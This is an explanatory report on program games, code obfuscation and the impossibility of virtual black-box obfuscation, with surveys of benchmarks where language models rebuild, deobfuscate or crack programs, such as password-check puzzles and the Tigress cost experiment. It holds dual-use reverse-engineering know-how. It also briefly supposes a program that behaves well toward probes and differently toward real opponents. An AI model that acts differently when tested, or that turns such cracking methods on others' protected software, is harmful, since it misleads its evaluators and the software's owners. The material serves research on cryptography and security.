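# Program obfuscation and the limits of learning from an opponent's source code

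## Games between programs that read each other's code

Program obfuscation means rewriting a program to make its text unintelligible without changing what it computes. In cryptography, the ideal is that someone who reads the rewritten text learns nothing they couldn't learn by running the program.

In a program game, each player submits a program that takes the text of the other players' programs as input and chooses an action for the player. This can sustain cooperation that ordinary play rules out. The cooperation seems to depend on the code being readable, which obfuscation prevents.

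### The Prisoner's Dilemma

The standard test case is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

| | Column: C | Column: D |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row therefore does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for Column. Defecting is still better if Column randomises and cooperates with probability q, because Row then expects 3q from cooperating and 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q from defecting, which is larger by 1 + q.

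A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. Anyone who cooperates with positive probability would gain by defecting instead, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, and each player gets 1 when both could have had 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that, for this argument, each player needs to know only their own payoffs, not whether the other is rational.

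### Submitting a program instead of a move

Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) modifies the game so that the players submit programs to a shared computer, which runs them. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that another program can open and compare with something else. Program games depend on this double role, which Tennenholtz traces to John von Neumann's early work on computer design.

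Players 1 and 2 submit programs p₁ and p₂. Player 1's action is p₁(p₂), the output of p₁ when its input is the text of p₂, and player 2's action is p₂(p₁). The players receive the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for that pair of actions. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which the choices are programs, so neither player gains by replacing only their own program.

The definition has to account for programs that never stop. If two programs each simulate the other before choosing an action, each simulation contains another and neither program ever reaches a decision. Tennenholtz avoids this problem by using a programming language that has no loops. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) allows a default action, such as defection, for any program that fails to halt.

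Mutual defection is still an equilibrium when programs can read each other's code. If both players submit a program that ignores its input and defects, neither can gain by submitting something else. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that every equilibrium of the ordinary game in which players don't randomise remains an equilibrium when each player submits a program that always plays their equilibrium action. Letting programs read each other's code also creates further equilibria, some of them much better for both players.

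### CliqueBot

The simplest cooperative program is CliqueBot, a name that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, use for the following rule:

> If the opponent's program text is identical to this program's text, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.

If both players submit CliqueBot, each copy sees that the other program's text matches its own and cooperates, so both players get 3. If player 2 submits any other program, player 1's CliqueBot defects, and player 2 gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, both less than 3. The same holds for player 1, so a pair of CliqueBots is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot also never gets 0, because it cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, which cooperates back.

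Several people found this program independently. Howard (1988) called it MIRROR in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and learned just before printing that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) cites McAfee, Howard, a 1998 book by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, and Tennenholtz for it.

Howard shows that a program can recognize an exact copy of itself without being given access to its own source. Many later authors simply grant that access. Howard's program consists of a set of instructions followed by a copy of those instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check that the opponent's program begins with the quoted passage, and that the rest of it is the same passage in quotation marks. Any text that passes both checks is identical to the program itself. The program therefore doesn't need to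 contain a copy of its full text, which would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. Howard's working version takes 37 lines of BASIC.

He also imagined a tournament in which every entrant plays every other once. With five CliqueBots, five programs that always defect, and the payoffs in the table above, each defector earns 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each CliqueBot earns 3 in its four games against other CliqueBots and 1 in its five against defectors, for a total of 17.

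Howard's construction requires a program to recognise its opponent's text, but the two programs need not be identical. A program could check only the subroutine that its opponent uses for the Prisoner's Dilemma and ignore the rest of the code. Howard also describes a pair of different programs, each of which recognises and cooperates with the other but does not recognise itself. He uses these examples to answer the objection that two copies of the same program are really one player and so face no dilemma.

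CliqueBot's main weakness is fragility. In Filan's interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who has written several papers on the subject, notes that one extra space in one of the programs is enough to produce mutual defection. The harmless-looking rewording "if the two programs are different, defect, else cooperate" has the same effect. Filan adds that the reworded program also behaves differently from the original, which matters a good deal for obfuscation. Each program cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. Players who want to use CliqueBot therefore have to agree on the exact characters beforehand.

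Accepting less than an exact match of the opponent's code is riskier. As Oesterheld remembers it, many entries in an early tournament searched the opponent's code for particular words, and the winner contained those words but defected anyway.

If the players can agree on a text, though, exact comparison can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions, possibly at random, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others could hold them to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that amount is 1, since a player whose opponent defects can still defect. Suppose the agreed program makes player 1 always cooperate and player 2 cooperate with probability 2/3. Player 1 then expects a payoff of 2 and player 2 expects 11/3, about 3.67. This lopsided bargain is still an equilibrium, because if either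 player submits a different text, the other's program defects and the deviator gets at most 1.

Other programs try to avoid the need for matching text. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies one called "defect unless proof of cooperation", which searches for a proof, up to a set length, that the opponent will cooperate with it, and defects if it finds none. Simulating programs run the opponent's program and respond to the result. Two of these could simulate each other forever, so some cooperate with a small probability instead of starting another simulation.

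### What runs, and what the opponent can see

All of this assumes that the program a player submits is the program that runs. In Tennenholtz's set-up the shared computer guarantees it. Critch and colleagues make the same assumption when they let each agent see the other's "true operating procedures". Without it, a player could display CliqueBot, run a program that always defects, and collect 5 while an opponent who really runs CliqueBot gets 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar worry about people whose intentions are visible, asking why anyone should expect them to carry out an intention if they would benefit from ignoring it. A submitted program escapes this worry only because its owner cannot reconsider after submitting it. The rest of this report also assumes that an obfuscated program is the one that runs, even though it may be impossible to understand.

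How much a player can see of the opponent's program is a separate question. Duclaux and colleagues build a family of games that ranges from full sight of that program to no information about it. Only three of these cases are needed here.

- **The text.** The player's program receives the opponent's code, as in the original program game. It can compare the code character by character, search it for proofs, or run it.
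- **Black-box access.** The player's program can run the opponent's program on inputs of its choice and see the outputs, but it cannot see the code. Each such run is a query. In a program game the input to a query is itself a program text, and the answer is the action that the opponent's program would take against it.
- **Nothing.** The opponent's program might be anything, and no observation bears on which.

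Source code reveals at least as much as black-box access, since anyone who has the code can run it. At the bottom of the scale, the opponent's program learns nothing about mine, so the old argument applies in full. That program's action cannot depend on what I submit, and I gain by submitting a program that defects. Duclaux and colleagues confirm that choosing a program then amounts to choosing an action in the ordinary game. They consider the middle of the scale more realistic, and give the example of a deployed AI model that outsiders can query without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour.

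Obfuscation is hard to place on this scale. The opponent receives the program's code, so formally this is the first case, but obfuscation is meant to make that code no more useful than black-box access.

### Terms from cryptography

Whether a reader can understand a program's source code depends on how much computing the reader can do. A reader with unlimited time could run the program on every input of a given length and record the outputs, and no rewriting of the code could prevent that. Cryptographers therefore promise security only against an efficient attacker, meaning an algorithm that may make random choices and whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the security parameter λ. The honest parties choose this number, which sets the length of the keys, and the attacker knows it.

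An attacker can always guess, so a security proof shows only that the chance of success is negligible, meaning that for every constant c, it falls below 1/λᶜ once λ is large enough. Ciampi, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, gives the example of a secret key of λ random bits. An attacker who tries t different keys finds the right one with probability t/2^λ. For λ = 128 and 2⁶⁰ tries (about a billion billion), the probability is 2⁻⁶⁸. More generally, a polynomial number of tries, each with a negligible chance of success, still has a negligible chance overall, so an efficient opponent can't raise its chance above negligible by sending more queries.

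Faster computers help the defender more than the attacker. In another of Ciampi's examples, a scheme takes λ² steps to use and 2^λ steps to break. If computers become four times as fast, honest users can double λ without waiting any longer, while the number of steps needed to break the scheme rises to 2^(2λ). One weakness of the definition is that it concerns large λ and guarantees nothing about any particular key length. For example, the function 2^(−√λ) is negligible, yet at λ = 100 it is still about one in a thousand.

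A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to invert. An attacker given f(x) for a randomly chosen x has only a negligible chance of finding any input that f maps to the same value. The hash functions that websites use to scramble stored passwords are candidates. A website can quickly check a password against the scrambled version, but recovering the password from that version should be infeasible if the password was random enough. No function has been proved to be one-way, and such a proof would also prove that P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of complexity theory. Cryptographers therefore assume that one-way functions exist and build on that assumption.

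Much of the theory of obfuscation concerns circuits. A circuit is a program written as a fixed network of logic gates, with inputs and outputs of fixed length. It has no loops, so it always halts, and the number of gates limits how much work it can do. Programmers can convert any program into a circuit once they fix its input length and a limit on its running time, so they lose little by using circuits. Two circuits are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, even if their gates differ.

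An obfuscator is an efficient procedure that turns a program into a functionally equivalent one whose text is meant to be unintelligible. The strictest version of that aim is unattainable for programs in general, but weaker versions are achievable and are enough to cause problems in a program game. If a player obfuscates a program before submitting it, the opponent's program still receives the full text of what will run, and can run that text or compare it with another. The open question is how much of program equilibrium remains if the opponent's program can no longer interpret the text.

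## What an opponent learns by running a program or reading ordinary code

An obfuscator leaves a program's behaviour unchanged, so it can't hide anything a reader could learn by running the program. In a program game, running an opponent's code can reveal a lot, because players can use it to test how the opponent would treat their own program.

Suppose player 1 obfuscates a program that always cooperates. Player 2 can't understand the code, but can run it against a program that defects, see that it still cooperates, and earn 5 by submitting the defector. If both players submit simultaneously, as in Tennenholtz's version of the game, player 2's program has to run these trials itself during play. A player who gets the code in advance can test many programs and submit whichever does best.

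### A price and a password

How much queries reveal depends on what the program does with its secret. Suppose a program sells something for its owner, whose reservation price, the lowest they would accept, is a whole number of dollars between 1 and 1,024. The program accepts any offer at or above that price and rejects anything lower. A buyer who knew the reservation price would offer exactly that amount.

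The buyer can find the lowest price the program will accept by repeatedly halving the range of possible prices. Suppose the range is 1 to 1,024 and the price is 700. The program rejects an offer of 512, so the price must lie between 513 and 1,024. It accepts 768, which leaves 513 to 768, and rejects 640, which leaves 641 to 768. Offers of 704, 672, 688, 696, 700, 698 and 699 finish the search. Ten queries are always enough because 1,024 is 2¹⁰, while nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 prices. A finer scale barely helps the owner, since a billion possible prices take only 30 queries.

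No obfuscator can prevent this, because the ten answers are part of the behaviour it has to preserve. The owner could change the behaviour instead, for example by making the program randomly reject one acceptable offer in ten. The buyer would then make each offer three times. An acceptable offer is rejected all three times only once in a thousand, so 30 offers find the price with a probability of at least 99%. The random rejections also lose the owner some sales. Limiting the number of offers works only if the program runs on the owner's server, because a buyer who has the code can always start again with a fresh copy.

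Suppose the program cooperates only with programs whose text begins with a particular password of 128 random bits, and defects against all others. Each wrong guess rules out one of the 2¹²⁸ possible passwords. After 2⁴⁰ queries, about a trillion, the chance of having found the right one is 2⁻⁸⁸, or about one in 3 × 10²⁶. Similarly, CliqueBot cooperates with a single text and defects against every other.

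If the password appears in plain view in the code, a reader finds it without any queries. Reading then reveals something that running the program doesn't, so an obfuscator has something to protect. Cryptography can hide a trigger of this kind. In the price example, reading the code revealed nothing more than running it did. Obfuscation can protect only what queries don't already reveal, and it may not be able to hide all of that.

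Small details of a program's behaviour can determine whether an opponent can learn a secret by running it. If the program's output showed how many of the password's 16 bytes were correct before the first mistake, an opponent could find them one at a time, with at most 256 tries for each and 4,096 in total. The running time could reveal the same information, because a program that compares the bytes in order and stops at the first mismatch takes very slightly longer when more of the initial bytes are correct.

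### Learning from queries

Computer scientists call the general problem learning from queries. A learner chooses inputs, sees the outputs, and has to produce a program that behaves like the hidden one. A family of programs is learnable in this sense if a single efficient algorithm succeeds for every program in the family, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the length of the secret. Finding an n-bit price takes n queries, while finding a random n-bit password takes about 2ⁿ⁻¹ on average, so a ten-bit password, no longer than the price, takes about 512.

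An opponent also learns faster by choosing the inputs. Ten chosen offers between 1 and 1,024 are enough to find the selling program's price. Someone who only watched the program respond to random offers in that range would have to see both 699 and 700 to be certain that the price is 700, which takes about 1,500 offers on average.

The standard of success also matters. A program that always defects agrees with the password program on all but a 2⁻¹²⁸ share of possible opening strings. A learner graded on average agreement could submit it and get a nearly perfect mark despite missing the only case that matters.

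Even for a learnable program, queries don't reveal everything in its source code. The buyer learns that the price is 700, but not that the owner got it by adding a margin of 80 to a cost of 620. The owner can hide that without cryptography by doing the sum beforehand and writing only 700 in the program. More generally, if a learner can rebuild a program from its outputs, the owner can run the learner first and hand over the rebuilt version, whose source code contains nothing that queries wouldn't have revealed.

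### Rebuilding programs from their play

Most game-playing programs are more complex than a price rule and less closed than a password check. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of such a program a language model can rebuild from its behaviour. It used 75 programs that language models had written for coding tournaments in five games: poker, BattleSnake, Halite, RoboCode and RobotRumble. The programs were the top 15 of 40 candidates for each game and ranged from 29 to 443 lines of code.

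Twelve models tried to reconstruct these programs without seeing the code. In each of five rounds, the model received records of 20 games between the hidden program and various opponents. It could also write up to five opponents, called probes, to draw out particular behaviour. A probe is very close to a query in a program game, since its input is a program, but the hidden programs responded only to their opponents' moves, not to their code.

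GPT-5, for example, studied a hidden BattleSnake program by writing an opponent that chose among safe moves in a fixed order. The model then looked at positions where two moves would each bring the hidden program's snake closer to food. It concluded from the results that the program ruled out unsafe moves, headed for the nearest food, and preferred vertical moves when two were equally good.

Rahmani and colleagues ran each reconstruction on positions from new games that the hidden program had played, and measured the distance between the two programs' actions on a scale from 0 to 1. Every model began with the same simple starter program, and its score is the percentage by which its best reconstruction reduced the starter's average distance. For example, if the starter's distance is 0.50 and the reconstruction's is 0.14, the score is 72%.

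GPT-5 achieved that score, the highest in the main comparison. The lowest was 34%. GPT-5.5 later reached 83% with more reasoning and better coding tools. No model in the main comparison produced near-perfect copies of more than 7 of the 75 programs. How well a program played was almost unrelated to how hard it was to reconstruct.

Probing helped less than the price example might suggest. Four of the models also ran without probes. Adding probes lowered DeepSeek v4 Pro's average distance from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15, and made almost no difference to the two weaker models. A probe is only useful if it is designed to test something specific, and GPT-5.4-mini often submitted opponents that did nothing. The programs also seem to have shown most of their rules in ordinary play, which left less for probes to uncover.

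The scores are averages over the positions that the hidden program normally reaches, so a copy could score very well and still lack a rule that applies only in rare positions. Rahmani and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that different programs can behave almost identically over any limited number of games.

### What a reconstruction is worth

A partial copy may still be good enough to exploit. To test this, Rahmani and colleagues held a tournament in which five language models wrote programs to beat 20 of the hidden programs, five in each of four games. Some challengers knew only the rules of the game. Others also had the code recovered in the earlier experiment, and a third group had the true source code. Every challenger could revise its program over five rounds of 30 simulated games each. The main text gives 540 runs and an appendix gives 720, but only 540 fits the reported total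 of about 81,000 simulated games.

All five models won more often with the recovered code than with none, and more often still with the true source. The challengers that did worst without any code gained the most from having it. The true source gave GPT-5 a large advantage at first, but this advantage faded over the rounds as GPT-5 learned to win without the code. DeepSeek v3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast hardly improved through play alone, so the code remained valuable to them throughout.

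For obfuscation, the useful comparison is between giving challengers the recovered code and giving them the true source. A perfect obfuscator would force an opponent to work from behaviour alone, so it could remove at most the extra benefit these challengers got from the true source over the recovered code. The size of that benefit is uncertain because the tournament used the five programs in each game that the models had reconstructed most faithfully. With less faithful reconstructions, the recovered code would have helped less, and the advantage of having the true source would have been larger.

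The hidden programs were also easier to study because they never adapted to their opponents, concealed their strategy, or reacted to being probed. A program in a program game can do all of these things, since it receives the text of whatever program is querying it. For example, it could behave well towards anything that looked like a probe and differently towards a real opponent.

### Reading strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma

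An opponent with the code can also read it. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) used a benchmark called SPARC to test how well language models do this. SPARC contains 239 human-written Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model has to predict whether each strategy will cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

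Strategies often have revealing names, so Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also made two altered versions of each program. In the masked version, they removed the comments and replaced the strategies' names with uninformative ones. In the renamed version, they replaced every name in the code, including variable and function names, with random strings. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

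| Model | Original | Masked | Renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6 | 88.0 | 84.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6 | 84.2 | 83.4 |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1 | 85.1 | 83.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, reasoning step by step | 83.0 | 80.1 | 75.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B, answering at once | 68.5 | 66.4 | 49.8 |

The best models did almost as well without the names, so they must have been following the logic of the code. Qwen 2.5 Coder fell to chance level when it had to answer immediately. Models also made significantly more mistakes on strategies that randomise. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

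SPARC measures reading, but querying the program could also answer its question. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner obtained the correct answers by running each strategy for ten rounds, and an opponent with the code could do the same. No obfuscator could keep those answers secret, however hard it made the code to read.

In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 play repeated program games, in which each copy could study its opponent's last program before writing its next one. At first, the submitted programs often inspected the opponent's code during play. This soon became much less common, but more than 90% of the later programs still showed some sign of responding to the opponent's previous program. This suggests that the model was reading the opponent's code and adapting between rounds, so its programs no longer had to do so during play. Someone who obfuscates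 a program in this setting therefore has to hide its workings from whoever writes the next opposing program, as well as from that program itself.

### Ordinary obfuscation

Renaming is the mildest of many methods that software companies use to protect their code. These methods come with no proof of security. *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code* describes their purpose as hiding proprietary logic and making reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its released form) harder.

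Several stronger obfuscation methods recur in the research. Dead-code injection adds instructions that never affect the result. Control-flow flattening cuts a program into small blocks and puts them all inside one loop that picks the next block by number, so the layout of the code no longer shows the order of the steps. An opaque predicate is a condition that always gives the same result, though a reader can't easily tell. Virtualisation translates the program into instructions for an invented machine and packages them with an interpreter for that machine.

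In early tests, obfuscation hindered language models much as it hinders people. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 explain game-playing programs in plain English and then asked a second copy to rebuild each program from the explanation. The more useless code the researchers added to a program, the less the rebuilt version behaved like the original.

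Newer results depend heavily on the task. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) contradicts the impression from SPARC that names hardly matter. On one benchmark, renaming cut the success rate from 76.5% to 40.2%, while control-flow flattening cut it only to 73.3%. On another, dead code hurt performance most. Redirecting the model's attention, without retraining it, raised the score on renamed code to 78.3%, so the code still contained the information the model needed, but the model had failed to use it. Sometimes changing the instructions is enough. *Analyzing Chain of Thought (CoT) Approaches in Control Flow Code Deobfuscation Tasks* (2026) found that five models were significantly better at undoing flattening and opaque predicates when asked to reason step by step.

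Virtualisation is harder to undo. *OASIF* (2026) tested an open model with 14 billion parameters, small by current standards, on code virtualised by three commercial products. The model's success rate was 43.5% on Code Virtualizer, 32.9% on VMProtect and 8.7% on Themida. Special training raised these rates to 59.4%, 49.8% and 14.5%, even though it hadn't included any of the three products' virtual machines.

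Passwords are the clearest example of what ordinary methods fail to protect. *CrackMeBench* (David and Gervais, 2026) gave AI agents small compiled programs that check a password, serial number or file, and asked for an input that the program would accept. The agents had five minutes and three attempts. Guessing a long random password by running the program would be hopeless, but the agents could also take the program apart and work backwards from the check. GPT-5.5 solved 11 of 12 newly generated puzzles, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 and Kimi K2 solved 5. Half of these puzzles used tougher defences, such as opaque predicates or data that stays encrypted until the program runs, and GPT-5.5 still solved five of those six. However, the programs were only 17 to 54 lines long, and GPT-5.5 solved only 3 of 8 older puzzles by other designers.

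### Decompiling released software

Much commercial software is not deliberately obfuscated, but its makers release it only in compiled form, as instructions for a processor. Compiling discards names, comments and much of the program's structure. Many different source texts can compile to the same instructions, so nobody can recover the original text with certainty. Kohli, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that in practice decompilation aims for a readable program that does the same thing. Such a program is enough for an opponent in a program game.

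Kohli and colleagues tested current methods for recovering code from compiled programs on 45,000 samples. Recovery got worse when the compiler had rearranged the code aggressively for speed, and much worse for languages other than C. Removing the remaining names mostly just made the recovered code harder to read.

By the autumn of 2026, AI agents were decompiling whole products. In October, decomp.dev, a site where hobbyists had worked together to rebuild the source code of video games, announced that it was closing. Its administrator said that a moderately sized game used to take a team years, and that recent models speed up the work significantly (Koebler, 2026, *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*). The security firm Intezer used AI to rebuild source code for the messaging program Slack, Apple's Finder and a piece of malware (Zorz, 2026, *AI reverse engineering let researchers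 add a new feature to Slack*).

These projects can take a lot of time and computation. *500+ Billion Tokens Later* (Heumann, 2026) describes three months of work with AI agents on a popular first-person shooter. The work used more than 500 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens* identifies the game as the 2009 version of *Call of Duty: Modern Warfare 2* and reports that 83% of the rebuilt functions match the original byte for byte. A program that negotiates a price or plays the Prisoner's Dilemma would be far smaller.

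### What makes undoing obfuscation expensive

The most detailed cost figures come from Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding*. In an April 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover an eight-character password from different versions of one program, most of them protected with Tigress, an academic obfuscator. The model solved 8 of the 20 versions that produced a result. An attempt on the unprotected program cost $0.43 and took two minutes. Flattening raised the cost to $1.27, and one form of virtualisation raised it to $6.00 and the time to 25 minutes. The model solved none of the seven versions that combined several heavy layers of protection.

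Combining methods hindered the model more than using a stronger setting of any single method. When the researchers applied Tigress's most aggressive options to six versions that the model had already solved, the model solved all six again. The largest increase in cost, from $1.47 to $6.60, came from combining flattening with needlessly complicated arithmetic. This pairing makes each function very long, and a language model can process only a limited amount of text at once.

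The researchers also had the model help design defences against itself. One defence scattered the password check across 20 of 3,000 similar-looking functions. The model broke the first version for $2.56 by spotting a pattern that all the functions shared. After the researchers varied the pattern and added more decoys, the model failed, at a cost of $8.83. Another defence hid the check inside an encryption library, where it ran only if the user asked for encryption method number −1. When nobody told the model to look for anything hidden, it described only the harmless library.

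A third defence wrapped the program in 100,000 layers of encryption. A computer can unwrap them all in about 55 milliseconds, but the model spent its entire $10 budget trying to unwrap them itself. The defence worked only because the experiment's rules didn't let the model run the program. In a program game, the opponent can run the code, let it decrypt itself and then read what is left in memory. Elastic Security Labs expects this kind of defence to weaken as AI agents become able to run the programs they analyse.

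It isn't clear how far a larger budget would have helped. The Elastic researchers thought that the model could probably have finished even a doubly virtualised program with unlimited time and a little guidance. Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Reveree*, give some reason to doubt this. They tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models on 88 reverse-engineering puzzles and recorded the stage at which each attempt failed. On hard puzzles, the models usually recovered the program's structure but then failed to understand what it did. Few of these attempts succeeded with a larger budget or more reasoning effort.

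Better models have helped much more. *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) reports OpenAI's results on SRE-Bench, a set of reverse-engineering challenges built from private programs. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68.7% of them within four attempts, while GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% on its first attempt and 99.2% within four. An obfuscated program that this year's models can't read may therefore be readable next year, which matters if the program has to stay in use.

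Ten dollars per program is a serious obstacle for a company that screens thousands of suspicious files a day, which is the use Elastic Security Labs had in mind. But a player negotiating a single contract worth thousands of dollars can easily justify spending ten dollars to learn how the other side's program will behave.

None of these experiments tests cryptographic obfuscation. Ordinary methods disguise or scatter the program's steps but leave them in the text, where a reader with enough skill and patience can put them back together. A cryptographic scheme is meant to come with a proof that any efficient reader who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be infeasible. Its protection would then grow with the security parameter λ, whereas the protection from Tigress depends on how many transformations its user combines and how good the reader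 is. Cryptographic schemes are also far too slow for the software these models have taken apart, so the models' success with Tigress or compiled games is no evidence that they could break one.

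## Code that reveals only its behaviour, and why it is impossible in general

An obfuscator can't hide what a program does, so the most a player could want is that the opponent gains nothing else from having the code. A player with an obfuscator this good could safely hand over a program that negotiates for them. *Hopes, fears, and software obfuscation* (Barak, 2016) lists bidding agents for electronic auctions among the possible uses. In 2001, though, Barak and six co-authors proved that no obfuscator can achieve this for every program. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010) gives the full proof.

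### The definition

Barak and colleagues set three conditions for a virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscator O. For every circuit P, the circuit O(P) must give the same output as P on every input. Its size may exceed that of P by at most a polynomial factor. The third condition concerns secrecy. For every efficient algorithm A, there must be an efficient algorithm S and a negligible function ε such that, for every circuit P,

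> | Pr[A(O(P)) = 1] − Pr[S^P(1^|P|) = 1] | ≤ ε(|P|).

Here A is the reader, which receives the obfuscated text and outputs a single bit, its answer to a yes-or-no question about the program. S is the simulator, which must do as well as A without the text. The notation S^P means that S can query P, and 1^|P| is a string of |P| ones, which tells S the size of P. This size also serves as the security parameter. In words, if an efficient reader can answer a yes-or-no question from the obfuscated text, some efficient algorithm can answer it about equally well from queries. S may depend on A, but the same S must work for every circuit.

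Suppose A reads an obfuscated version of the selling program, whose reservation price is 700, and decides whether the price is above 500. A simulator can match A by offering 500 and seeing whether the program rejects it. But if A instead looks for a comment recording the owner's cost of 620, and outputs 1 if the cost is above 600, no simulator can match it, because queries never reveal the cost. An obfuscator that left the comment in place would therefore fail the definition.

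The definition restricts A to one bit because allowing A any output would make it too strong. S would then have to produce, from queries alone, something equivalent to whatever A can produce from the text. Since A can output the text itself, S would have to write a working copy of the program, which is infeasible if the program is hard to learn. Only learnable programs could meet this definition, and their owners could already protect them by handing over a version rebuilt from queries.

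Barak and colleagues chose the one-bit version because it is the weakest of the natural definitions. If no obfuscator can satisfy it, none can satisfy the stronger ones.

### Running one program on another

The proof begins with two programs, which Barak and colleagues call C and D. Here they are called Lock and Tester, because C and D already stand for cooperating and defecting. Both programs contain the same two secrets, α and β, which are random strings of k bits.

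- **Lock** takes a string x. If x = α, it outputs β. Otherwise it outputs k zeros.
- **Tester** takes the text of a program, runs that program on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β. Otherwise it outputs 0.

Lock is much like the password program from the previous section, with α as the password. The proof also uses a third program, Zero, which outputs k zeros on every input.

A reader who holds obfuscated versions of Lock and Tester can run Tester on Lock. Tester then runs Lock on α, gets β and outputs 1. This always works, because obfuscation doesn't change what either program does. If the reader holds Zero instead of Lock, Tester outputs 1 only if β is all zeros, which has probability 2^−k.

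A simulator that can only send queries, by contrast, gets zeros from Lock unless it guesses α, and 0 from Tester unless it submits a program that turns α into β. It can try to write such a program, for instance one that outputs the same guess at β on every input, but each attempt succeeds with probability of only about 2^−k. An efficient simulator will therefore almost certainly see only zeros, just as it would if Zero had replaced Lock.

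To match the reader, the simulator would have to output 1 almost always when it queries Lock and almost never when it queries Zero. But it almost always receives the same answers from both, so it must output 1 about equally often in the two cases, which is a contradiction.

The reader in this argument only passes Lock's text to Tester, without finding α or β or understanding a line of either program. Someone limited to queries gets a list of outputs for the inputs they thought to try, while someone with the text has a short program that can be run on any input, including α, which the reader doesn't know but which is written into Tester.

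Tester can't let its input run forever, so if the input is still running after a fixed number of steps, Tester stops it and outputs 0. Obfuscation may slow Lock down, but for programs of this kind the definition also limits the slowdown to a polynomial factor. The designer of Tester can therefore set a time limit that any obfuscated version of Lock will meet.

### Joining the two programs

So far the reader has held two obfuscated programs, but the definition guarantees secrecy for only one. Barak and colleagues fix this by combining Lock and Tester into a single program with one extra input bit. The program behaves as Lock if the bit is 0 and as Tester if it is 1. A reader can make two copies of the obfuscated program, fix the bit at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and run the second copy on the first. Querying the combined program is no more useful than querying Lock and Tester separately,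 so the simulator can do no better than before.

In a lecture titled *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, Block (2026) compresses the argument into one program, here called Q, with a third random secret γ:

- If the input is α, output β.
- If the input is a program that outputs β when run on α, output γ.
- Otherwise, output an error symbol.

Running an obfuscated copy of Q on its own text reveals γ. The copy runs that text as a program on α and gets β, because the text behaves exactly as Q does, so the copy outputs γ.

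A query to Q succeeds if it is either α or a program that turns α into β. According to Block, the chance that q queries produce anything except error symbols is at most 2q/2^λ, where λ is the length of each secret. For 128-bit secrets and a trillion queries, that is less than one in 10²⁶, whereas a reader of the code needs only one run.

### Circuits too small to read each other

This proof relies on programs that accept inputs of any length. Howard's short BASIC program, for instance, can read a text of any length. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, and its description must list all of those wires and its gates, so the description is longer than any input the circuit can take.

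Two circuits therefore can't both read each other in full. A circuit's description is longer than its input, so a circuit that reads another's full description must have a longer input than the other circuit has. Two circuits can't each have a longer input than the other. For the same reason, a circuit can't read its own full description.

When Lock and Tester are separate circuits, the designer can give Tester enough input wires for an obfuscated Lock. This fails if they are joined, because each half of the obfuscated joint circuit is the whole circuit with one input bit fixed. The two halves are therefore about the same size, and the Tester half has too few input wires to take the Lock half as input.

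Barak and colleagues get around this by feeding Lock to Tester one gate at a time. Their new Tester contains a secret encryption key and answers three kinds of query:

1. Given a number i, it returns an encryption of the i-th bit of α.
2. Given two encrypted bits and a type of gate, it decrypts the bits, applies the gate and returns an encryption of the result.
3. Given k encrypted bits, it returns α if they decrypt to β, and zeros otherwise.

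A reader who holds Lock's circuit first collects the encrypted bits of α, then asks Tester to apply each gate in order to the encrypted values on its input wires. After the last gate, the reader has an encryption of β, Lock's output on α. A query of the third kind then returns α. If Lock has 50,000 gates and k is 128, the reader needs 128 + 50,000 + 1 = 50,129 queries. No query needs to contain more than a few encrypted values, except the last, which contains 128, so the attack works however large the obfuscator makes Lock.

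Someone who can only query Lock doesn't have its circuit to evaluate gate by gate. They could write a circuit of their own and have Tester apply it to the encrypted α, but the result would stay encrypted, and the third kind of query reveals nothing unless that result is β. Barak and colleagues also had to show that the second kind of query doesn't weaken the encryption. They prove that no efficient querier would notice if Tester answered all these queries with encryptions of 0.

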